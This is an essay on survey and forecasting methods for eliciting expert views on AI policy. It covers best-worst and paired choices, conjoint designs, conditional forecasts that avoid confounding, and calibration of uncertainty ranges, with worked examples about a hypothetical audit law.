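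In a related format, experts give exchange rates between options. For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, a blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) to value various goods relative to one extra alignment researcher graduating from a training programme. The blogger excluded 11 of the 61 respondents, mostly for failing a comprehension question. The median answer equated one researcher with $125,000 given to a good grantmaker.

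According to one reader, the results implied that a 5-point improvement in US AI policy was worth about as much as 13 technical academics or 32.5 "good video explainers", which the reader found far too low for a government that can bind all the leading labs. Another objected that "5%" was badly defined. The questionnaire defined it as a shift from the 50th to the 55th percentile of possible policies, by the respondent's own standards, so its value depends on how much better the respondent thinks the 55th percentile is than the 50th, which may be very little. Still, readers could dispute the figure of 32.5 video explainers more easily than they could have disputed a rating of 4 out of 5.

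In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities invited 229 people it considered knowledgeable to take its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, and 107 responded. They said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. Respondents did not have to divide a fixed budget among the goals, so they could welcome funding for all 53.

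The public announcement doesn't include the answer scale or the findings. The results are in a separate document, and Rethink Priorities expects anyone who reads it to follow a policy on sharing the information. A team member later warned that the survey predates ChatGPT and may seem to have odd omissions.

A scale for rating policy options should include negative answers. Muehlhauser, an employee of the funder Open Philanthropy, published 12 ideas for US AI policy in April 2023 and warned that further analysis might show them to be harmful on balance. On a scale from "no value" to "high value", an expert who thinks an option would do harm has to give the same answer as one who thinks it would achieve nothing. Asking experts to divide 100 points among the options has the same problem, because they can't give an option fewer than zero.

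### Choosing between two options

The researcher can also present two options and report the share of respondents who choose each. The best recent example in AI policy, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), surveyed the public rather than experts. It asked 1,007 likely US voters a series of such questions in June 2026.

One option was to ban new data centers from the voter's community. When the alternative was to allow data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose the alternative. When the ban was worded the same but the alternative included guardrails, such as safety requirements and retraining for workers, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the alternative.

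The two questions are not logically equivalent, so this is not a framing effect. A voter who prefers regulated data centers to a ban, and a ban to unregulated ones, should choose the ban in the first question and reject it in the second. But a newspaper that reported only "57% support a ban" would mislead its readers.

With several pairs, researchers can estimate a strength *s* for each option. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a respondent prefers option *i* to option *j* is

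*s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

Three of the institute's questions compared guardrails, a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems, and no regulation. Voters preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%, and the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. In the model, these results make guardrails 3.1 times as strong as the ban, and the ban 3.7 times as strong as no regulation. The model therefore predicts that 92% of voters with an opinion would prefer guardrails to no regulation, and 91% did.

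The same calculation fails for data centers. It predicts that 77% would prefer regulated data centers to unregulated ones, but 92% did. Those two options differ only in the guardrails, while any comparison with the ban also involves whether people want a data center nearby. One number per option can't represent both considerations. A survey about audits, licences and bans could easily have the same problem, so researchers should check whether their model predicts choices between pairs of options that they did not use to fit it.

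The descriptions of the options can also tilt the result. The AI Policy Institute says the questions in its *AI Toplines* (2026) paired each option with its strongest objection, but the wording is less balanced for the choice between guardrails and no regulation. The text for guardrails mentions preventing bioweapons and the loss of human control, but no costs. Guardrails won by 78% to 8%. A plainer question, on whether safety review before release should be required or voluntary, split 65% to 22%. Every question offered "not sure", so the choices weren't strictly forced.

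### Varying the features of a law

In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between packages whose features the researcher varies at random. Suppose 40 experts each make five choices between two versions of the audit law. The threshold is 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, the auditors come from private firms or a government agency, and the maximum fine is 1% or 3% of revenue. That makes 200 pairs, or 400 versions, half with each threshold.

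The experts choose 116 of the 200 versions with the higher threshold and 84 of the 200 with the lower one. These shares, 58% and 42%, are the marginal means. The difference, 16 percentage points, is the average marginal component effect, which is the change in the probability that experts choose a version when the threshold rises from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, averaged over the auditors and fines.

The effect looks smaller than the experts' preference for a higher threshold because, in about half of the pairs, both versions have the same threshold, so it can't affect the choice. If the thresholds differ in exactly 100 pairs, the experts chose the higher one in 66 of them.

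*Governing Artificial Intelligence* applied this method to the public. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries each compared nine pairs of proposals. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its purpose was safety rather than innovation. This effect was about four times as large as that of who would develop the rules or whether the rules would be national or international. Both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs, so the 12-point difference implies that respondents chose safety roughly 61% of the time when one proposal was for safety and the other for innovation.

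Respondents chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time, but the random design kept this bias from favouring safety or innovation because each came first equally often. Chinese respondents also rated all proposals higher than people elsewhere did, probably because they use rating scales differently. The choices avoided this distortion because respondents could pick only one proposal from each pair. The ratings were still useful for measuring absolute support, which the choices alone could not show. Even proposals with the less popular features averaged above the midpoint.

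A feature can have a positive average even if most people don't prefer it. For example, a minority who always choose by the threshold can outweigh a majority who slightly prefer the opposite threshold but decide mainly by the fine.

Nobody seems to have published a conjoint or best-worst survey of AI experts on policy. The closest study is *Elite-Public Perceptual Dynamics on AI Governance*, a conjoint experiment with South Korean public servants and members of the public, scheduled for a conference in April 2026. Its title calls the officials "legislative experts", so they probably know more about passing laws than about AI. Results from the general public are a poor substitute. In the seven-country study, people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety than other respondents.

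### Policies that need each other

All of these formats assume that the options compete, which is only sometimes true. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 US voters whether AI progress should be paused, slowed down, maintained or accelerated, which are mutually exclusive options. It also asked whether companies, governments or international institutions should be responsible for managing the risks, but those three could share the work.

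Some policies depend on others. Muehlhauser's list includes licences for developing the most advanced models, and he notes that security requirements for those models would be hard to implement without licensing. The same may be true of audits, since a government can't enforce an audit of a model it doesn't know about. Suppose an expert believes that an audit law alone would prevent 10 severe incidents, licensing alone would prevent 5, and the two together would prevent 40. If asked to choose one, the expert would pick the audit law, and licensing would look like the weaker option, even though the expert believes that adding it to the audit law would prevent 30 more incidents.

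The researcher could offer "both" as an option when there are two or three measures, but 11 measures have 2,048 possible combinations. A conjoint experiment can include each measure in a random half of the packages and test whether one measure adds more when another is present. For the same margin of error, estimating this interaction takes about four times as many answers as estimating a single measure's average effect.

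### How many answers are enough?

Best-worst scaling has no agreed minimum sample size. *Can language enhance physical therapists' willingness to follow Choosing Wisely recommendations* covered 60 recommendations by showing each participant seven sets of four, and its researchers judged from experience that 100 participants would be enough. With 107 respondents, as in the Rethink Priorities survey, this design would show each of 53 goals about 57 times and give a middling goal's score a margin of error of about 0.18. With 24 experts, the size of RAND's panel, the margin would be about 0.39, too wide to separate most of the goals.

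A shorter list helps. If those 24 experts judged RAND's 11 categories in 11 sets of five, each category would appear 120 times. The margin would still be about 0.2 if opinions were very mixed, because the answers would come from the same 24 people. With that margin, the survey could separate the most popular categories from the least popular, but could not rank the ones in the middle.

With paired choices, 11 options make 55 pairs. Only a direct comparison can settle the order of two neighbours in the ranking, because no other option lies between them. Even an expert who answered 50 randomly chosen pairs without a mistake would have only a 35% chance of having compared all ten pairs of neighbours. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) likewise concludes that researchers who select pairs at random need to ask almost all of them. A program that picks each pair based on earlier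 answers needs at most 29.

*Stability of Ranking-dependent Pair-wise Comparison Patterns in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) builds on earlier findings that suggest experts also make larger errors when options are close together in the ranking. It cites experiments in which people estimated physical quantities, such as the lengths of steel rods, and made their largest errors near the middle of the range. Errors in policy judgements may not follow the same pattern, but readers should trust the top and bottom of an expert ranking more than the middle.

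Conjoint experiments need the most answers. In the seven-country study, the effect of who develops the rules was only about three points. A researcher would need about 240 experts making nine choices each just to bring the margin of error down to three points, and more if each expert's choices were closely related. A panel of 40 could detect only large effects, such as the 16 points in the audit example.

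For a small panel, it makes sense to start with ratings and use best-worst questions only for the options that ratings can't separate. The five highest-rated practices in the 2023 survey of AGI safety and governance specialists would have been good candidates. Asking respondents to pick the best and worst of the five would have taken less than a minute and could have shown whether third-party audits were anyone's first choice.

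## Can experts say what a policy would change?

An expert who picks an audit law as the best of five options may think it would prevent half of all severe incidents, or only one in a hundred. To find out which, a researcher can ask for two forecasts of the same outcome, one with the law and one without it. If the expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2035 at 4% without the law and 3% with it, the expert thinks the law would lower the risk by one percentage point, or a quarter.

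Each answer is a conditional forecast, an estimate that assumes something about the world. The two forecasts should assume worlds that differ only in the law and its effects. *Causality* (2018) defines causes in the same way. Under its definition, education causes earnings if a policy that changed people's education, without directly changing anything else, would change their earnings.

A single forecast can't replace a pair of forecasts, one with the policy and one without, because it already includes the respondent's guess about what governments will do. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of officials who believe a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases and order social distancing, which keeps cases down and makes the forecast wrong. A forecast of how many cases there would be without distancing avoids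 this problem.

### A helpful law that looks harmful

Suppose an expert sees a 30% chance of a serious AI accident next year. Congress would pass the audit law with 80% probability after an accident and 10% otherwise. An accident would also be a bad sign about the technology. Without the law, the expert puts the risk of a later catastrophe at 10% if there has been an accident and 2% if there hasn't. The law would halve either risk. Out of 1,000 imagined futures, the expert would expect the following:

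| Future | Number | Risk of catastrophe | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, law passes | 240 | 5% | 12 |
| Accident, no law | 60 | 10% | 6 |
| No accident, law passes | 70 | 1% | 0.7 |
| No accident, no law | 630 | 2% | 12.6 |

The law passes in 310 of the 1,000 futures, and 12.7 of those (4.1%) end in catastrophe. It doesn't pass in the other 690, and 18.6 of those (2.7%) end in catastrophe. So if a researcher asks "How likely is a catastrophe if this law passes?" and then "How likely is it if the law doesn't pass?", the correct answers are 4.1% and 2.7%. The researcher then subtracts one from the other and reports that the expert thinks the law would make a catastrophe more likely.

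The expert thinks 22 of the 1,000 futures would end in catastrophe if somebody imposed the law in all of them, compared with 44 if nobody imposed it in any. The law's marginal effect is to lower the chance of catastrophe by 2.2 percentage points.

In symbols, let *C* be a catastrophe, *L* the law and *A* an accident. The question about the law passing asks for

P(*C* | *L*) = P(*C* | *L*, *A*) P(*A* | *L*) + P(*C* | *L*, no *A*) P(no *A* | *L*),

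while the effect of the law depends on

P(*C* | do(*L*)) = P(*C* | *L*, *A*) P(*A*) + P(*C* | *L*, no *A*) P(no *A*),

where do(*L*) means that someone imposes the law from outside, whatever else has happened. The two lines differ only in the weight on an accident, which is 77% in the first and 30% in the second. That is enough to reverse the conclusion. With these numbers, the law would have to remove about two-thirds of the risk before the first comparison made it look even neutral.

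The error can also make a law look more effective than it is. If the governments that pass audit laws are mainly competent ones that also handle AI better in other ways, risk will be lower where the law has passed even if the auditors achieve nothing.

Critics of futarchy, a proposal to choose policies using betting markets' forecasts of their results, have made the same point. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* compares such markets to the evidence on vitamin D. People with high levels die less often, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest the vitamin itself does little. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example much like the accident one. Whether Kim Jong-Un still leads North Korea affects both Hillary Clinton's chance of becoming US president and the chance of a nuclear attack on the country. The market then shows a link between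 her election and an attack, although her election wouldn't cause one.

### Wordings that avoid the trap

A respondent who reads "if this law passes" will wonder why it passed. The researcher can supply a reason that reveals nothing else about the world: "Suppose Congress tosses a coin tomorrow to decide whether to pass this law. How likely is a catastrophe by 2035 if the coin comes up heads and the law passes? How likely is it if the coin comes up tails?" The scenario is odd, but anyone who has read about a clinical trial will understand it. If a coin toss seems too silly for a panel of officials, a plain instruction may be enough: "Do not treat the law's passage as a sign that there has been an accident or that politicians have become more worried."

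Alternatively, the researcher can ask about the accident openly. The expert gives the risk with and without the law after an accident, then the same two figures for a future with no accident, and finally the chance of an accident. The effect is

0.3 × (5% − 10%) + 0.7 × (1% − 2%) = −2.2 percentage points.

This takes five numbers instead of two, and it deals only with the common causes the researcher has thought of, whereas the coin deals with every common cause.

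Respondents should be asked to hold constant only things the law could not change, such as an accident that happens before the law. If they had to assume that developers would spend the same on safety with or without audits, they would have to ignore one of the main ways an audit law could work.

Some respondents will read "if this law passes" as "if someone imposed this law", and the researcher can't tell from the two risk figures alone which reading each one used. To find out, the researcher can also ask how likely it is, in each case, that a serious accident came first. An expert who has kept everything else equal will answer 30% both times, while one who has treated the law's passing as evidence of an accident will say something like 77% and 9%.

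### Six policies for the American economy

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about six policies. They told respondents to set aside the political or other conditions under which the United States might adopt each policy. Respondents forecast economic growth and the labour-force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), first assuming that the country implemented none of the policies by the end of 2026, and then assuming that it implemented exactly one. Those who supported a policy said that the country should implement it "with at most minor alterations".

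The economists' median effects for 2030, their support and opposition, and their median estimate of each policy's chance of adoption were:

| Policy | Annual growth (points) | Participation (points) | Support | Oppose | Chance of adoption by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | +0.1 | +0.5 | 71.8% | 19.9% | 10% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 | 62.3% | 17.6% | 10% |
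| "Manhattan Project" for AI | +0.3 | 0 | 55.8% | 17.0% | 15% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 0 | −2 | 37.4% | 38.2% | 0.4% |
| Tax on AI's electricity use | 0 | 0 | 30.5% | 45.9% | 6.6% |
| Job guarantee at $15 an hour or more | 0 | +1 | 13.7% | 56.8% | 0.8% |

These effects are bigger than they look. The United States has about 270 million people aged 16 and over, so half a point of participation is well over a million people. The growth figures are averages over the five years from the start of 2025. A policy that begins at the end of 2026 can affect only the last three of those years, so an average effect of 0.3 points means 0.5 points in each year the policy is running.

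The economists' support for a policy does not seem to match the effects they expected it to have. They expected the job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy, but supported it least. They expected unemployment insurance to have no effect on either outcome, yet a clear majority supported it. The three policies with no expected effect on participation drew support of 62%, 56% and 31%.

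None of this is irrational. People want unemployment insurance so that those who lose their jobs can pay the rent, and neither outcome measures that. Higher participation isn't obviously good in itself. A job guarantee raises it almost by definition, but several economists thought the jobs would be unproductive, and one called the programme "expensive make-work". If participation fell under a basic income, some of those leaving work might be parents who are glad to stay at home.

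Comparing groups shows more directly that support depends on something other than these forecasts. Superforecasters expected the job guarantee to raise participation by 1.7 to 2 points, depending on the pace of AI progress, and the public expected 2 points. Yet 57.1% of the public supported it, compared with 28.9% of superforecasters. AI experts expected the electricity tax to reduce growth slightly and economists expected no effect, yet more of the AI experts favoured it (42.3% against 30.5%). A better test would compare individuals within a group, for example to see whether economists who expect larger benefits from a job guarantee are more likely to support it.

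The median estimate can also be zero when experts disagree about the direction of an effect. On unemployment insurance, some economists argued that benefits keep people in the labour force because claimants have to look for work, while others argued that 18 months of generous payments would discourage recipients from taking a job.

Respondents also estimated the effects under rapid AI progress. In that scenario, the job guarantee's effect on participation doubled to 2 points, and the Manhattan Project's effect on growth fell from 0.3 to 0.2. The fall may be partly due to the question's design. Some respondents thought the project would raise growth by making rapid progress more likely, but an estimate that already assumes rapid progress excludes that benefit. Karger and colleagues therefore also asked how likely each pace of progress would be if the project went ahead. Diminishing returns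 are another possible reason for the fall.

However, they didn't ask about support under rapid AI progress. An economist who opposes a basic income today but would want one if machines took most jobs could only answer "no" or "unsure", though a legislator would want to know about that condition.

The last column shows how much respondents had to set aside when told to ignore politics. For America to adopt a basic income by the end of 2026, conditions would have had to be very unusual, perhaps an economic emergency. Respondents had to ignore those conditions and imagine the country they knew with a monthly payment added, which some probably did better than others.

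### Twenty-four risks and one bundle of mitigations

Saeri and colleagues compared whole scenarios. Between September and November 2025, they surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each of those risks, the expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, first for business as usual and then for a future with "pragmatic mitigations". The highest level, catastrophic, included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030.

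With mitigations, the number of risks with a probability of catastrophe above 10% fell from 18 to five, but every risk remained above 5%. The probability fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities (such as deception or weapons design), from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states).

The biggest falls were mostly among the biggest risks. Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations: experts may find these risks easier to reduce, work on them may already have started, or large probabilities may have more room to fall. Comparing proportional falls partly corrects for the last of these. The estimated probability of a catastrophic outcome fell by about 58% for competitive dynamics and by about 39% for power centralisation, from 18% to 11%. This suggests the experts thought it would be easier to restrain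 a race than to stop a few organisations accumulating power, although the estimates are too rough to put much weight on the difference.

Mean severity also fell by a similar amount for all 24 risks, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale. Fraud, environmental damage and AI misalignment are very different problems, so it would be surprising if pragmatic efforts worked about equally well on each. Some experts may have lowered every rating by about the same amount because they saw the word "mitigations". A researcher could test this by showing each expert only one of the two scenarios, but would need a much larger panel.

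Saeri and colleagues say that they did not ask which mitigations would work, which ones anyone should implement, or how tractable each risk was. Their priorities therefore rest on how dangerous each risk seems, not on how hard it would be to reduce. An official can cite the survey as evidence that experts expect action to help, but not as support for an audit law in particular, since the experts might have credited all of the improvement they expected to better computer security. Saeri and colleagues recommend a separate Delphi study of the mitigations.

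### Safeguards against biological misuse

A study from 2025 did name its safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave:

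- 0.3% with no special assumptions;
- 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to carry out certain hazardous laboratory work;
- 0.4% if AI had done so but safeguards were in place.

The safeguards included measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing a model's restrictions, and a legal duty on sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Based on the median estimates, the safeguards together would remove nearly nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

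This design avoids the accident trap because the last two forecasts assume the same AI ability, so the expert has no reason to treat the presence of safeguards as a sign of how dangerous AI has become. But the main result is for the whole package, and a government that can afford only half of it needs the figure for that half.

The experts also put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. The forecast was conditional, so it was still useful despite the mistake about timing. An official could move from the 0.3% estimate to the 1.5% one as soon as the test results came in.

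That step is questionable, though. An expert who thought the result was at least five years away, and was asked to imagine it happening by early 2026, may have pictured AI advancing rapidly in every respect. Some of the increase to 1.5% would then reflect that imagined pace of progress rather than the skill the test measures. One model could pass the test early without AI advancing as quickly in other respects.

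### Very small probabilities

If the baseline risk is 0.3%, a law that removed a tenth of it would change the answer to 0.27%. Hardly anyone can tell these numbers apart by introspection, and a respondent who rounds to one decimal place will report no effect. Answers about low probabilities also depend heavily on the question's format, as the survey about human extinction showed.

Asking experts what proportion of the risk a policy would remove avoids part of this problem. Suppose a bad format makes everyone's probabilities ten times too high, so that the experts in the biological study say 12.5% and 4% when they would otherwise have said 1.25% and 0.4%. The apparent benefit of the safeguards grows from 0.85 to 8.5 percentage points, but the proportion removed is 68% either way. Experts may also know more about the proportion. Someone who has spent years screening DNA orders can say something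 useful about how many dangerous orders get through without knowing how many people want to start an epidemic. Researchers can ask about the size of the risk separately, perhaps with different experts.

Researchers can also ask about outcomes less remote than a catastrophe. At a two-day workshop in 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute had experts and forecasters estimate the effects of possible AI policies. For policies on computer hardware, participants forecast whether more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, with and without the policies. The two median probabilities were 17 percentage points apart, and both were around the middle of the scale, where people are more used to thinking. Only five or six people answered the average question, so the gap is weak evidence about hardware policy. The forecast is also useful only to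 the extent that the number of leading organisations is linked to the harm people worry about.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

The audit law will either pass or not, so at most one of an expert's two forecasts can ever be checked against what happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* distinguishes accuracy about the condition that occurs from accuracy about the one that doesn't, and an estimate of the marginal effect needs both kinds of accuracy. If the United States ends 2026 without any of Karger and colleagues' six policies, their respondents' forecasts for a country with no new policy can be compared with events in 2030, but none of the effects in the table can.

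Experts also have less incentive to be honest when forecasts about rejected policies can't be scored. Suppose a legislature pays experts for accurate forecasts and promises to adopt whichever of two laws has the better forecast. An expert who knows a lot about the first law can safely give a falsely pessimistic forecast for the second, because nobody can score that forecast if the second law is rejected. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the best-looking option doesn't reliably reward truthful answers, but choosing with some randomness can, as long as every option has a chance. For instance, if the less promising law had a 5% chance of adoption, the legislature could pay 20 times as much for accurate forecasts about it to make up for the small chance that they are scored.

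Legislatures won't pass laws at random, but a regulator might well use a lottery on a smaller scale. If there were only enough auditors for half of the new models in the first year, the agency could choose which ones to audit at random, and experts could forecast the rate of incidents among audited and unaudited models. Researchers could then check both forecasts against the actual rates. Comparing the two groups would still miss part of the law's effect, because developers who might face an audit would probably be more careful with all of their models.

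The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a similar attempt, based on a randomised trial by Active Site of whether access to AI models helped novices with molecular biology lab work. Active Site wanted people to forecast the trial's results and to record in advance how their estimates of biological risk would change depending on those results. Once respondents had seen the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of the risk moved much closer together. A trial can settle one of the beliefs behind a forecast of an epidemic, although it cannot test the forecast itself.

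Another reply is that the exact effects don't matter. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) argues that a decision-maker needs the right ranking of the alternatives, which even biased estimates can provide. This works if the errors are similar for every option. If all the experts overestimate the effect of every safety law by half, the best law still ranks first. But the accident trap can distort the ranking, because a law that Congress would pass only after a disaster looks worse than an equally good one that could pass in a quiet year. A ranking also doesn't show whether the top option is better than doing nothing, unless doing nothing is one of the alternatives.

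### Policies that work together

Suppose an audit law and a licensing law would each halve whatever risk remained. If the risk started at 4.4%, the first law to take effect would cut it to 2.2%, and the second would cut it to 1.1%. The first would lower the risk by 2.2 percentage points and the second by 1.1, although the two laws are equally effective. An expert's estimate for the audit law therefore depends on which other laws the expert assumes are in force. Several American states now have their own laws on frontier AI, so two experts could easily make different assumptions.

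Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts with none of their six policies in place and with each policy alone. This gave every policy the same starting point, which makes the effects comparable, but one policy's effect could depend on another. Their version of unemployment insurance let people draw benefits while they retrained, so it might do more in a country that also paid for the training. Each person already had to make 56 forecasts, covering seven policy situations, two outcomes, two dates and two assumptions about AI progress. Covering all 64 combinations of the six policies would have required 512 forecasts per person.

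A survey has room to ask about one or two pairs of policies that a government might enact together. For audits and licensing, four forecasts (neither law, audits alone, licensing alone, and both) would show how much experts think the effect of each law depends on the other.

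## How can experts show uncertainty about a quantity?

An expert who estimates that the audit law would cut severe incidents by 15% may be almost sure of that figure, or may think anything from 0% to 50% is plausible. A legislator should treat these two answers very differently but can't distinguish them from the number alone, so the researcher also has to ask how far off the estimate could be.

### One opinion in four formats

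Suppose the expert thinks a cut of about 15% is most likely, with one chance in ten that it will be smaller than 5% and one chance in ten that it will be larger than 25%. A researcher could record this opinion in four ways.

| Format | What the expert enters | What the researcher still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Range | "I am 80% sure that it is between 5% and 25%" | Which values inside the range are most likely |
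| Percentile forecast | 10th percentile 5%, 50th percentile 15%, 90th percentile 25% | How far the outermost tenths extend |
| 100 points over bands | Below 0%: 3; 0–10%: 23; 10–20%: 48; 20–30%: 23; above 30%: 3 | Where the probability lies within each band |
| Drawn range | An ellipse on a scale, from 5% to 25% | How sure the expert is that the ellipse contains the answer |

A plain range also doesn't show how the remaining 20% probability is split between values below the range and values above it. An expert who expects little from the law but sees some chance of a great success might put 2% below and 18% above. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to divide points among bands, each representing a level of harm.

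As with ratings, the bands or scale need to go below zero, because some experts may fear that the law would increase severe incidents by driving developers to less careful countries.

### From three percentiles to a curve

Three percentiles are enough to fit a complete distribution, if the researcher is willing to assume its shape. In a normal curve, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.563 standard deviations apart. With percentiles of 5, 15 and 25, the mean is 15 and the standard deviation is

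(25 − 5) / 2.563 ≈ 7.8.

The researcher can now read off probabilities the expert never stated, such as a 26% chance that the law cuts incidents by more than 20% and a 3% chance that it increases them. The points in the table come from this curve.

Another expert might give 5, 10 and 20 as the 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile. A normal curve can't fit all three numbers because it is symmetrical, and here the 90th percentile is twice as far from the median as the 10th. A normal curve centred on 10 with the same distance between the outer percentiles would put them at 2.5 and 17.5. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the cut follows a normal curve, fits all three exactly because 10/5 equals 20/10.

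The choice of curve matters most at the extremes. The lognormal curve gives a 2.1% chance of a cut above 30%, about 70 times the chance under the normal curve. It also rules out an increase in incidents, whereas the normal curve gives an increase a 4% chance. *Eliciting Beliefs as Distributions in Online Surveys* (Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller, 2021) uses a beta curve, which can be lopsided but stays between 0% and 100%, so it also rules out an increase. The three percentiles don't show whether the expert thinks the law could increase incidents, so the researcher has to ask.

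Often no standard curve passes through all three points, so the researcher picks the closest one, as AI Impacts does when it fits gamma curves to dates. Single-peaked curves can't represent the view of an expert who thinks that lobbyists will either weaken the law until it achieves almost nothing or leave it alone, so that it prevents 30% of incidents. That expert's median might be a value they consider very unlikely. Experts can record both peaks if they allocate points to bands of values instead.

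Experts who see the curve fitted to their answers can notice if it doesn't match their views. *Update of the Scientific Opinion on the risks to plant health* describes a European panel on a plant disease whose members agreed on the 1st and 99th percentiles, then the median, then the quartiles, and then reviewed the fitted curve. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, recommend two tools, SHELF and MATCH, that draw the curve as soon as an expert has answered. A simple online survey could show a sentence instead: "Your answers imply about one chance in fifty that the cut will exceed 30%. Is that right?"

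### Ranges that are too narrow

People are well calibrated if the ranges they are 80% sure of contain the truth 80% of the time. The ranges usually contain it less often, which is a form of overconfidence. Moore and Healy write in *Trouble With Overconfidence* that when people give ranges they are 90% sure of, on questions such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. Falconer and colleagues cite a finding that experts are overconfident too, with as few as 65% of their 95% ranges containing the true value.

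In experiments that Soll and Klayman published in 2004, ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been, and overconfidence depended heavily on the question format. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) explain in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* that Soll and Klayman replaced the request for an 80% range with two questions. One asked for a number that the true value had a 90% chance of being above, and the other for a number that it had a 90% chance of being below. The two versions are logically equivalent, but the two-question version modestly reduced overconfidence, which favours asking for percentiles rather than a range.

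*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) reports three studies in which 79 specialists predicted rates of infectious disease or populations of marine invertebrates. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, a better result than in earlier research. If errors follow a normal curve, ranges like these need to be about 29% wider to contain the truth 80% of the time. For the first expert on the audit law, that would raise the standard deviation from 7.8 to about 10.

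Hansson, Juslin and Winman, in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, suggest that people reason from a handful of remembered cases. This may explain why people are often realistic when they judge the probability of a given range but very overconfident when they produce a range themselves. A proportion in a small random sample is right on average, but the sample's spread tends to miss the extremes. Suppose an expert remembers how well five audit laws worked in other industries and uses the worst and best results as the limits for an AI audit law. Even if the AI law were another random draw from the same population, its result would fall outside those limits a third of the time.

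### Asking for confidence last

People seem to know that their ranges are too narrow when asked afterwards. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people gave ranges at a set level of confidence, such as 90%, and later rated those ranges as much less likely to be right, such as 50%.

The four-step question takes advantage of this. For the audit law, it would be:

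1. Realistically, what is the smallest percentage by which the law would cut severe incidents?
2. Realistically, what is the largest?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true figure lies between your smallest and largest values?

In two of their studies, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues compared the four-step question with a three-point question that set the confidence level in advance. The four-step version reduced overconfidence by about 0.6 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be tiny or very large. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a broader procedure in which experts answer alone, discuss the results and answer again. This procedure can include the four-step question.

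Because each expert chooses a different level of confidence, the researcher has to convert the ranges to a common level before comparing them. The usual method stretches or shrinks each side in proportion. With a best guess *g*, a lower limit *l*, an upper limit *u* and a stated confidence of *c*%, the 80% range runs from

*g* − (*g* − *l*) × 80/*c*  to  *g* + (*u* − *g*) × 80/*c*.

If an expert gives a range of 10 to 20 around a best guess of 15, with 50% confidence, the distance from the best guess to each end is multiplied by 1.6, so the range becomes 7 to 23. Anyone copying the formula should check it with an example like this, because *Assessing the Risk of a Canine Rabies Incursion in Northern Australia* prints it with the two confidence levels swapped, which would shrink the range to about 12 to 18.

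Even the correct formula is only a rough approximation. If the expert's belief follows a normal curve, an 80% range is 1.9 times as wide as a 50% range, so the result should be 5.5 to 24.5. When the expert starts from 95% confidence, the formula instead leaves the range too wide. It can also produce impossible limits, such as a cut of more than 100%.

Ranges also seem to be more accurate at moderate levels of confidence. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* summarises work by Budescu and Du, who found that 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges about right and 50% ranges too wide. A researcher who sets the confidence level in advance should therefore probably avoid 90%.

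### Do bands make people less overconfident?

Haran and colleagues tried a different remedy. They divided all the possible answers into bands, asked people for the probability of each band, and calculated a 90% range from those probabilities. They then compared how often these ranges and ordinary 90% ranges contained the true answer.

| What people estimated | Participants | From bands | Ordinary range |
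|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 103 | 88% | 74% |
| Temperature in Washington a month ahead | 116 | 74% | 29% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 77% | 54% |

In the Pittsburgh experiment, people also gave 5th and 95th percentiles, which did no better than the ordinary range. The two temperature experiments are weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests, because the participants in each one predicted temperatures in a single city over a few days. If those days had been unusually hot, every format would have looked worse. The experiment on presidents covered 16 different answers and found the same advantage for bands.

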